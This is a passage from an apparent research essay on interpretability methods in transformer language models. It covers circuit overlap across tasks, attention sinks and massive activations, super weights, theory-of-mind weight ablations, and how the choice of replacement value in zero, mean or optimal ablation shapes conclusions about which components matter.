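Li and Subramani suggest that reusing components may help models to generalise. Their data give this idea limited support. Overlap was greatest between related tasks, as we would expect if models reuse components. The two sets of ARC questions had an overlap of 0.76 to 0.96 in coarse circuits, and under RelP both also overlapped heavily with CopyColors. But all three are multiple-choice tasks, so the shared components may only deal with choosing a letter. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", where the shared components might weigh the evidence or merely produce the answer. Reuse also does not easily explain why the circuits for logic and for choosing a name were identical in Gemma, since it is hard to see why both tasks would need exactly the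 same set of reusable operations.

Stronger evidence comes from the names and colours tasks in GPT-2 Medium. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that the two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads (the 78 per cent mentioned earlier). They also found that, in both tasks, some heads detect that a word has appeared before, and this affects which word the mover heads copy to the output. Inhibition heads direct the movers away from the repeated name in the names task, while a different set of heads directs them towards the right colour in the colours task.

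The model chose the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active during this task but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues made three inhibition heads attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes.

That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because they had to know the right answer to mark the other two colours as wrong. The effect on the mover heads is more informative, since they had not altered those directly. The movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This response is expected if the heads work as they do in the circuit for names, but would not be expected from a head that merely kept the residual stream in working order.

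Merullo and colleagues also argue that circuits for different tasks do not always overlap like this. They found essentially no shared heads between the names circuit in GPT-2 small and a circuit that other researchers had found for judging which of two numbers is greater. This partly answers the objection that every task might need the shared heads. However, they traced connections only between attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute freely, while most of the components that all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B are MLP blocks. Related tasks could share a few heads because they use the same algorithm, and all tasks could share MLP blocks for some other reason.

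*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for formal tasks, which depend on the rules of a language, with circuits for functional tasks, which use language for something else, such as reasoning. The two types of circuit rarely overlapped, and most of the overlap was in MLP blocks. The paper also tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task by itself. On this measure, circuits for formal tasks resembled one another more than they resembled circuits for functional tasks, although they shared no consistent set of components. Counting shared components can therefore miss similarities in what circuits do, and it can also suggest similarities that don't exist.

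### What would settle the dispute

A researcher could start with the 14 shared MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the neurons that matter for the other five tasks, leaving the neurons for addition in place, and then testing addition. If the model can still add, the tasks use the same blocks but rely on different neurons within them. If accuracy on addition falls much further than it does after ablating equally many random neurons from the same blocks, the tasks depend on some of the same computation. There is reason to expect a mixed result, because Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B still reduced accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks by between 26 and 31 per cent.

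If several tasks do share a computation, the next step is to find out whether it is an operation they reuse or a condition that everything in the model relies on. The 25 heads in GPT-2 Medium would make a clean test because they are already predicted to carry out a shared selection algorithm. If they do, ablating them should ruin performance on both the name and colour tasks. The model should still be able to predict ordinary text that involves no choice between earlier words. It should also still be able to compare numbers, provided that GPT-2 Medium does this with different heads, as GPT-2 small seems to. If those abilities collapsed as well, and ablating 25 other heads from the same layers left them intact, the case for a shared selection algorithm would be much weaker.

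Even a clear success would show only that the two tasks reuse an operation, not that reuse is why models generalise. Li and Subramani ask whether high reuse on one task can predict how well a model handles related tasks. Researchers could test this by taking models of similar size and overall ability, measuring reuse on one set of tasks, and then measuring accuracy on related tasks that weren't used to find the circuits. If models with more reuse did no better on the related tasks, shared components might still be important to how models work, but there would be little reason to think they explain generalisation.

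## Components that almost every task relies on

One of the attention heads that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token. Many heads in ordinary transformers do this regardless of the prompt's subject. The pattern usually depends on a few very large activations, which in some models depend on a single weight. Damaging any of these can lower scores on almost every task, although none of them computes anything specific to one task.

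### Why heads attend to the first token

At each position, an attention head compares a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector for every token it can attend to. The better the match, the higher that token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. Because the weights always add up to 1, a head that copies names still has to attend to other tokens when the text contains no names.

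In most trained models, much of the attention goes to the first token, which every later token can attend to. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks in 2023. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues measured the effect in a 15-billion-parameter model they had trained in the ordinary way. The first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention on average, and 83 per cent in one layer.

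Suppose a head can see 100 ordinary tokens that each score 0, and a first token that scores 7. Softmax gives each token a weight proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to its score, so the first token gets 92 per cent of the weight (1,097/1,197) and the others share the remaining 8. If an ablation elsewhere in the model lowers the first token's score to 0, every other token's weight rises about twelvefold. The head then adds about twelve times as much irrelevant material to the residual stream. Many other heads do the same, so later layers get worse input whether the task is translation or addition.

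### Where the sinks come from

The first token reliably attracts attention because of a few abnormally large values in its residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted an activation as massive if it exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, at most four of about 40,000 activations qualified. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The massive activations always appeared in the same two channels (positions in the vector), at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They emerged in layer 2 and hardly changed until layer 30.

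Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values through models from the Llama and Qwen families. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a direction that one or two early MLP blocks amplify enormously. Over 98 per cent of the tokens in each model's vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The residual stream carries the values forward until a few late blocks add similar values with the opposite sign.

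In between, each layer normalises a token's vector by its size, as LayerNorm does before the logits. Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, with a value of 2,500 in one, −1,500 in another and 0.2 in the rest. Normalisation shrinks the small values to about 0.004, whereas they would become 1 in an ordinary token with 0.2 in every channel. This removes nearly everything that distinguished the first token from other tokens and leaves almost the same vector in every prompt. Heads can learn queries that match this vector, which gives them a sink in any text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think that sinks also help some heads concentrate on nearby words.

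*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) directly tests part of this account by changing one channel of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B, just before the MLP block that creates the massive activations. The channel's value is normally 8.81, and the first token gets 89 per cent of the attention in the next layer. That share stayed about the same for any value from −2.5 upwards. At −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 46 per cent. In Woodward's terms, the channel is an on/off switch rather than a dial. Switching it off only weakens the attention sink, so something else must also draw attention to the first token.

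Models also differ in when massive activations appear relative to sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two line up less closely in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which requires less computation.

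### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by overwriting them once, at the layer where they first appear, with zeros in one test and with their average over 100 sequences of text in the other. The table gives the perplexity of two models on three collections of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to choosing between five equally likely tokens. The last column gives the average accuracy on five sets of questions, where guessing would score about 40 per cent.

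| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

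Setting the same number of medium-sized activations to zero did not hurt performance. A researcher who had only the zero ablation, this control and one set of questions about everyday physics could conclude that up to four activations in layer 2 were necessary for physical common sense. She would be right in the sense that performance drops when they are set to zero. But the same activations would also seem necessary for predicting the next word of an old novel.

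The mean test shows that these numbers don't supply the model with information about physics. The model works equally well when they are identical for every prompt, so it can't depend on them for information about a particular prompt. Later layers do depend on the values being present and large. Both tests count as ablations because both remove any information the activations carried about the prompt, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the activations matter.

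Sun, Chen and colleagues call massive activations "indispensable bias terms". A bias term is a constant that a layer uses regardless of its input. The trained models they studied need massive activations, but language modelling probably doesn't. When the researchers trained models with explicit bias terms in attention, the models did not develop massive activations.

### Models that fail when one weight is gone

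Deleting even a single weight can do similar damage. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that this could destroy a model's ability to generate text, raising perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reducing accuracy to the level of guessing. These super weights lie in the matrices that MLP blocks use to write to the residual stream, and Yu and colleagues identified them as the source of massive activations.

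The result has held up where others have repeated it. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. In OLMo-1B, a small open research model, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples. In five other models, deleting weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that not all models have super weights, but it may only mean that size is a poor way to find them.

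Their results for OLMo-7B show how misleading a single task can be. Deleting the super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, which means the model could no longer produce sensible text. Yet its accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier of the two sets of science questions, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. Subramanian and colleagues explain that the model only had to rank four fixed answers, which a model can still do when it can't generate sensible text. A researcher who measured only ARC-Easy would see a drop of about 13 points, which looks much more like the loss of some scientific knowledge than like general collapse.

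They also asked whether training these important weights would improve performance on the task. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights in OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions and froze the rest. Accuracy fell from about 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64 per cent. Since they chose the largest weights, most of them were probably not super weights in the original sense. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that the weights whose removal hurts a task most store the model's skill at that task.

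Larger units can behave the same way. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made it produce repetitive, uninformative text.

### Models trained without sinks

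These ablations show that existing models rely on their sinks and massive activations. To test whether the tasks require them, Qiu and colleagues gave heads another way to contribute nothing. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. When these numbers are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing to the stream, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

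They trained 15-billion-parameter models with and without gates on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The value given for the largest activation is an average over layers.

| Model | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
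| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 52.75 |

The two models whose gates could close had almost no sinks and did better on all three measures. Extra size doesn't explain this. The most detailed gates added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for more attention heads only lowered perplexity to 5.953. A single gate per head did much better with just 1.6 million added parameters.

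Removing the sinks probably did not make the models better, though, because the last model in the table kept its sinks and still had lower perplexity than the model without gates. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute things it otherwise could not. We can fairly conclude that these models could do without most of their sinks without performing worse. The last model also supports the explanation of why sinks form, because sinks came back when the gates could not close.

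Sun, Canziani and colleagues independently got a similar result. Gates that responded to the current text greatly reduced sinks and removed massive activations, with little effect on perplexity, while gates that depended only on a token's position or identity left strong sinks. This makes sense if a head needs to switch off for some inputs and not for others.

They also removed the massive activations without removing the sinks. Their standard seven-billion-parameter model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a second normalisation step after each block reduced these to 520 and 9.8 and left sinks about as common as before. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each channel separately reduced them to 153 and 10.0 and made sinks more common. So neither good language modelling nor sinks require massive activations, even though setting those activations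 to zero in LLaMA2-7B is catastrophic.

Sinks may still be useful to a transformer that has no gates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing sinks made performance consistently worse, while weakening them moderately improved it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that poorly chosen training settings usually produced fewer sinks and higher perplexity. When they divided the same attention capacity into 512 small heads instead of 32 large ones, sinks became much rarer and perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.7, although small heads could be worse for other reasons.

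Results from a gated model refute the claim that exam questions or mathematics problems require sinks. The model's architecture is also different, so the results can't prove that an ordinary transformer could learn to manage without them. The tasks may still require what sinks provide, which is a way for a head to contribute little when its output wouldn't help. Ablating the sink can't distinguish a need for sinks from a need for this function, because it removes the trained model's only way of performing it.

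The ordinary model's reliance on sinks may even be a weakness. Qiu and colleagues first trained both kinds of model to handle texts of 32,000 tokens, and the two models scored almost the same at that length on a test of long-text skills. The researchers then stretched the models' position information to cover 128,000 tokens, and at that length the gated model scored 58.82 and the ordinary one 31.65. They suspect that the change disrupted the ordinary model's sinks, but they have no theory of exactly how.

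### Weights that seem to hold theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe. In a typical test story, James puts his keys in a drawer and goes out, and Linda moves them to a cabinet while he is away. The model has to predict where James will look for them. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched 15 language models for the weights that this ability depends on.

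They estimated, for every weight, how much a small change would increase the model's error on such stories. They did the same for ordinary web text and excluded any weight that ranked highly on both lists. This left at most 0.005 per cent of the weights in each matrix. They replaced each of these with the average of the other weights in its matrix and tested the model on new stories. They tried about 25 cut-offs for the size of the list and reported the one that reduced theory-of-mind performance most.

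Of the fourteen models that encode word order with RoPE (rotary position embedding), thirteen lost between 6 and 23 points. Llama3-8B, for instance, fell from 61.7 to 49.0 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B from 66.9 to 43.4. Changing the same number of random weights had almost no effect.

Wu and colleagues found damage well beyond social reasoning in the altered models. The models were worse at repeating a passage word for word, particularly a long one, and most of them did worse on MMLU. Petrova (2025) later wrote, in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, that social reasoning "originates from an exceptionally small and specialized subset" of the weights.

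They traced the damage to how attention encodes position. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between them reflects how far apart the tokens are. Some pairs of channels rotate quickly and others slowly, and the largest activations tend to occur in pairs that rotate at one particular speed. The sensitive weights were concentrated in pairs that rotate at about the same speed. Altering these weights increased the average angle between the first token's key and the queries from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees at the affected positions, and made the key slightly shorter. Together, these averages imply that the match fell by about a fifth. In one layer, more than 30 per cent of the attention sinks shifted, and some heads that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" attended to commas instead.

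Wu and colleagues think the weights support theory of mind in these models through position encoding. On their account, ablating the weights impairs social reasoning by damaging position encoding, and this damage doesn't mean they found the wrong weights. They add that scores fell most on the MMLU subjects closest to theory of mind, such as business ethics, while scores on mathematics and general facts fell less or even rose. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, told the Stevens Institute of Technology that models seem to use their patterns for tracking words and positions to form internal "beliefs" about people. This hypothesis is reasonable, because knowing where James will look requires the model to keep track of who did what, and in which order.

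The rival interpretation is that these weights help keep attention working, and that poorer performance on the stories is one of many effects of removing them. This explains the shifted sinks and the trouble with repeating text, which involves no beliefs. The scores for the different types of story also support it. Wu and colleagues included control stories in which James knows where the keys are, for example because he saw Linda move them or because she left them in the drawer. Across the 14 models with RoPE, average scores fell from about 41 to 32 per cent on false-belief stories and from about 63 to 50 per cent on control stories, a loss of about a fifth in both cases. Even when nobody moved the keys and a model only had to remember the drawer, scores fell by an average of 8 points. If the weights dealt specifically with beliefs that differ from reality, scores on the false-belief stories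 should have fallen more than scores on the controls.

Wu and colleagues tried to rule out general damage by excluding from the ablation the weights that mattered for web text and by measuring perplexity. This worked well in some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, which lost almost 8 points on the stories while its perplexity rose only from 7.82 to 7.86. It worked less well in others, such as Llama3-8B, whose perplexity rose by about a fifth. But even a nearly unchanged perplexity is weak evidence against general damage, because most words in an encyclopaedia article are easy to predict from the few words before them. A model could lose the ability to use earlier details with little effect on its average perplexity, and it would then fail at any task that depends on those details, social or not.

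The false-photograph test from psychology is a good control for this problem. Someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the child has to say where it is in the photograph. The story has the same structure as the one about James, but the outdated record is a picture instead of a belief. If altering the weights hurt performance on the stories about beliefs much more than on the stories about photographs, the case for a link to theory of mind would be far stronger. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that theory of mind in language models is integrated with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends. A good comparison should therefore also include some pragmatic reasoning tasks, where a drop would not count against the link.

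The fifteenth model, Jamba-1.5-Mini, does not use RoPE. Wu and colleagues ran the same search on it and found no set of weights that lowered its score on the stories when altered. In the altered version they reported, the score rose from 61.8 to 63.4 per cent. They conclude that Jamba handles theory of mind by a different mechanism. That may be true, but the unaltered Jamba answered the stories about as well as the best Llama models, so answering them does not require RoPE.

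## Does the damage come from the loss or from the replacement value?

Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B destroyed the model's performance, but setting them to their average did not, so the damage came from the zeros. Every ablation replaces one value with another, and later layers process the replacement like any other value, not as missing data.

### A component that always writes 5

Suppose a component adds 5 to one channel of the residual stream on every input. Another part of the network adds 1 to the same channel if the right answer is "yes" and subtracts 1 if it is "no". The next layer answers "yes" if the total exceeds 5. The total is always 6 or 4, so the network is always right.

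Now a researcher sets the component's output to zero. The total becomes 1 or −1, so the network always answers "no". If half the right answers are "yes", accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Accuracy would have stayed at 100 per cent if she had used the component's average output, 5, or any other constant above 4 and no higher than 6.

Suppose a component's output never changes. It carries no information about the input, and a fixed bias or a lower threshold in the next layer could replace it. Yet zero ablation lowers performance, because the zero has the same effect on the next layer as overwhelming evidence for "no". Judged by that drop, the component is necessary.

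*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean and the input-dependent variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper therefore treats a large drop under zero ablation as evidence only that the head is necessary "under complete removal".

Trained networks contain parts much like the constant writer. In the sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code, one attention head finds the quotation mark that opened a string, using a query that hardly varies with the text. Setting the query to zero raised the model's general prediction error by 0.000147 nats per token, but fixing it at a constant raised the error by only 0.000026. A constant query, which carries no information about the text, therefore avoided more than four fifths of the damage from zeroing.

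### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call these two sources of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the particular prompt. Spoofing is the effect of false information that the replacement value adds. This false information can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it can conflict with other components' outputs and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

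A simplified classifier shows how much the damage from losing information can differ from the damage caused by the replacement value. Suppose it receives two equally common inputs, relies on one component to tell them apart, and gives the right label a probability of 99 per cent. If the component's information were removed without false information replacing it, the best prediction would be 50 per cent for each label, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact predictions would be about 0.64 nats.

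Resample ablation does more damage than the loss of information alone. Half the time, it draws the component's output from the same kind of input, and nothing changes. The other half, the classifier assigns 99 per cent probability to the wrong label, with a divergence of about 4.5 nats. The average is 2.25 nats, around three and a half times the divergence from the loss alone. Accuracy is 50 per cent with or without the extra damage, so a researcher who measures only accuracy won't notice the difference.

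In language models, resampling can also mix up sentence structure. The Mary and John prompts come in several templates. Li and Janson give two example sentences, one about friends who find a bone at a store and one about two people having a long argument. Copying a head's outputs from one to the other, position by position, puts information about unrelated words in the wrong places. Resampling did relatively little damage on another task, where all the prompts share one template. In that task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about a conflict with a year later than the year the conflict started.

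### Searching for the best constant

Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's way of keeping spoofing to a minimum. They ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component, with everything else left as it is. The replacement must be statistically independent of the prompt, so that it reveals nothing about it. They then look for the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here X is a prompt drawn at random from the task, M(X) is the intact model's prediction, and M(X, a) is its prediction when the component's output is set to a. L is the loss, in this case the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, and E is the average over prompts. The component's measured importance, Δ_opt, is the average loss at a*.

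No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than optimal ablation. Zero and the mean are constants, so the search for the best constant already includes them. Resampling uses many different values, but its expected damage is an average of the damage each value would do as a constant, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. If zero ablation increases the loss by 0.5 nats and optimal ablation increases it by 0.1, at least 0.4 nats of the damage from zero ablation must come from spoofing, because both methods remove all the component's information about the prompt.

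Li and Janson use gradient descent to search for the best constant replacement, starting from the component's average output. The average would be the best constant if later layers responded linearly and the loss were squared error, but real layers are far from linear.

A change to the earlier example shows how the replacement value can cause the damage. Suppose the component writes 5 for English text and −5 for French. The next layer squares this number, adds the signal of 1 or −1, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds 25. The language makes no difference to the answer, because 5 and −5 have the same square. But if half the texts are French, the component's average output is 0, a value it never produces, and mean ablation reduces accuracy to 50 per cent. Resampling leaves accuracy at 100 per cent, because it replaces the output with either 5 or −5. A successful search for the best constant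 would also leave it at 100 per cent.

Sometimes even the best constant gives later layers wrong information. If a component's output always represents a particular city, there may be no value that later layers would treat as "city unknown". Li and Janson note that training with dropout could give zero this meaning, but would also encourage the network to spread the same computation over many components, making each harder to interpret.

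### How much smaller the damage becomes

Li and Janson compared replacement values on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John prompts. Counterfactual ablation, one of the methods they compared, replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. In the table, average damage is the mean divergence from the intact model's predictions. The next column gives, for the median component, the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method.

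| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson found that, for a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from losing the information in the component's output. They did not alter outputs at the first token position, so this isn't simply the result of overwriting an attention sink there. The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. Optimal ablation ranks components in much the same order as counterfactual ablation, but zero ablation ranks them quite differently.

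The differences are also large when researchers keep a circuit and ablate everything else. The best 1,000-connection circuit under optimal ablation had 62 per cent less loss than the best under mean ablation and 88 per cent less than the best under resampling. The circuit that researchers had worked out by hand also compared much better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss, whereas under the other methods an automated search found smaller circuits with about 85 per cent less. Li and Janson think the handmade circuit had looked poor largely because the values replacing the ablated components gave it false information.

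That is plausible, but fitting the constants to the task might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, since dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup name mover heads are a reason for caution, because they appear in the same model on the same task. If an optimal constant lets a backup take over, the result correctly shows that the model can do the task without the component, but it understates what the component normally does.

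The best constant also preserves whatever all the task's prompts have in common. Suppose a head signals on every Mary and John prompt that a name comes next. Its output is constant across these prompts, so the head will look unimportant under optimal ablation, although the same signal is informative in ordinary text. Gao and colleagues instead use a component's average over the model's whole training data, which would expose the head's contribution. This broader average is the better choice for studying how the model predicts a name at all, while a constant fitted to the task is enough for studying only how it picks *which* name.

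A replacement can also remove too little. Researchers have looked for where GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, recalls facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location by adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name and then restoring parts of the network. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 30.6 to 12.3 per cent. Replacing the embeddings with an optimal constant reduced it to 8.7 per cent, probably because the noisy embeddings still contained traces of the name. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability after optimal ablation, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent after noise. The result after optimal ablation points to fewer layers, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

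### The case against zero and mean ablation

Causal scrubbing, introduced in 2022, is a strict method of testing explanations of neural networks. Gao and colleagues describe two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a component as equivalent, researchers should be able to swap them without affecting performance. If it treats a component as irrelevant, they should be able to replace its output with any value the component produces on real text. The method's developers object to zero and mean ablation on three grounds.

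Both can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, as with the component that writes 5 or −5 but averages 0. They can also change the score unpredictably. Suppose a network that estimates house prices happens to give higher estimates when one irrelevant component is at its average. Mean ablation will then make its estimates worse for houses it overvalues and better for houses it undervalues, and neither change reflects anything the component contributes.

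A remaining objection is that fixing a component's output removes variation the network may rely on. Suppose a backup takes over whenever the main component outputs zero. Setting the main component's output to zero then doesn't lower performance, so the component looks irrelevant. If the researcher instead replaces its output with one from another prompt, the component stays active but supplies the wrong information, so the backup does not take over and performance falls.

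Li and Janson would count that last fall as spoofing. I would not treat the two positions as rivals, because they suit opposite claims.

To show that a component is necessary, researchers should use the gentlest replacement, because damage that a better replacement would have avoided is no evidence of necessity. The harshest replacement is the right choice for showing that a component is irrelevant, since that claim is more convincing if performance doesn't drop even then.

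### Why active units seem to matter more

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) set groups of units to zero in four networks that classify photographs. They first measured two properties of every unit. Selectivity was the difference between its average response to a given class, such as bookcases, and to other classes, and activity was its average response to all images. They divided each layer into 16 equal groups by these properties, zeroed one group at a time, and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

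Selectivity and activity together predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. In all four networks, zeroing the units that were both most selective and most active generally did the most damage. For bookcases, zeroing this group in one layer of AlexNet lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places. Zeroing equally selective but less active units usually did far less damage. A probe could also identify a class from units that responded mainly to other classes, but removing those units did not impair the network's recognition of that class.

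Hayne and colleagues conclude that the network relies on its active, selective units. But zeroing a unit that averages 20 changes its value much more than zeroing one that averages 0.2, so activity may predict damage partly because ablation changes active units more. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, since in AlexNet and VGG16 few groups of units mattered much apart from the most active and selective one. Setting each unit to its average over all images instead of zero would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove the unit's response to particular classes while preserving its usual level of activity.

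For small changes, the two contributions have a simple form. If a unit's activation is a and the output's sensitivity to it is g, zeroing the unit changes the output by about −a × g. Averaged over many inputs,

average of (a × g) = average a × average g + covariance of a and g

The mean-activation term depends on how active the unit usually is, and the covariance term depends on whether the unit is more active on the inputs where its activity matters most. Mean ablation leaves only the covariance term. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that the two terms were of a similar order of magnitude when researchers ablated single features in four language models. Under zero ablation, the covariance term was the larger one in 52 per cent of the estimates for GPT-2, but in only 17 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. A feature's usual activity can therefore account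 for much of its apparent importance.

### When different replacements agree

The choice of replacement often does not change the main conclusion. Li and Subramani found that coarse circuits were unspecific under both zero and mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first MLP block ranked highest whether researchers used zero, the mean or the output from a matched prompt, although the size of the effects varied.

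Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation on similar practical grounds. They concede that it is weaker than what causal scrubbing requires of irrelevant components, which was much harder for their circuits to meet in early tests. But they argue that unusual states matter only if the circuit depends on components it supposedly doesn't need, and that unpredictable effects are unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. They answer the worry about lost variation with their removal test, but harm from the replacement value can inflate that test's result.

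*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) makes the stronger claim that agreement between zero and mean ablation rules out an artefact of the mean replacement. The component that writes 5 or −5 is a counterexample. Its mean is zero, so the two ablations are identical and produce the same drop, even though lost information doesn't cause that drop. Agreement is informative only when the replacement values differ enough to disrupt later layers in different ways. Researchers should at least check how far a component's mean is from zero before counting the two results as separate evidence.

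If replacing a component's output with some constant leaves the model's predictions intact, the model doesn't need the component's information about individual prompts for that task, even if other values do damage. Harmful replacements can't show that the model does need this information, however many are tried, because an untried constant might be harmless. Optimal ablation searches systematically for the least harmful constant. If the search misses it, the measured damage is only an upper limit on the damage from losing the information.

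### Real losses that are neither specific nor irreplaceable

Suppose that replacing the head's output with the best constant anyone can find still lowers accuracy on the Mary and John prompts from 90 to 60 per cent. If the code replaced the right activation, the model very probably used information from the head about individual prompts. Zero ablation alone could not have shown this.

That information might not be specific to the task. The head may carry information about which words have already appeared, which would also help the model summarise an article or keep track of a variable in code. A better replacement constant removes false information from the test, but finding out how widely the model uses the true information requires testing the ablation on other tasks.

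A better replacement value also does not show whether another component could supply the same information. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablation finds the backup heads in GPT-2 small, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero as the replacement, 0.753 with the mean, 0.691 with resampling and 0.699 with random values matched to the head's usual mean and spread. Ranking them by ablating heads in combination scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four replacements. Changing the replacement value helped a little, but finding the backups reliably required ablating more than one head at a time.

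## What a selective deficit shows

In the invented table earlier, ablating component Y halved the score on names and hardly affected translation, addition or capitals. Even if a researcher found a real component like Y, using a harmless replacement value and a sensible control, that component might not deal with names. Neuropsychologists have long studied patients who lose one ability and keep the rest, and they have found several other explanations for such a pattern.

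### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call Y's pattern a single dissociation, because damage impairs one task and spares another. In *Physiological Psychology* (1955), Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed monkeys with temporal lobe damage that had trouble learning to tell objects apart by sight but not by touch. He pointed out that this might mean only that the visual task was more vulnerable. To rule that out, he wanted a double dissociation, in which damage somewhere else impairs the touch task about as badly and spares the visual one.

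In a well-known example from human memory, a patient known as K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two digits, but his long-term learning was normal. Another patient, H.M., could repeat digits normally but formed almost no lasting memories of new events. H.M.'s case shows that digit repetition can survive when long-term memory fails, so it is not simply the more fragile skill, as K.F.'s case alone might suggest.

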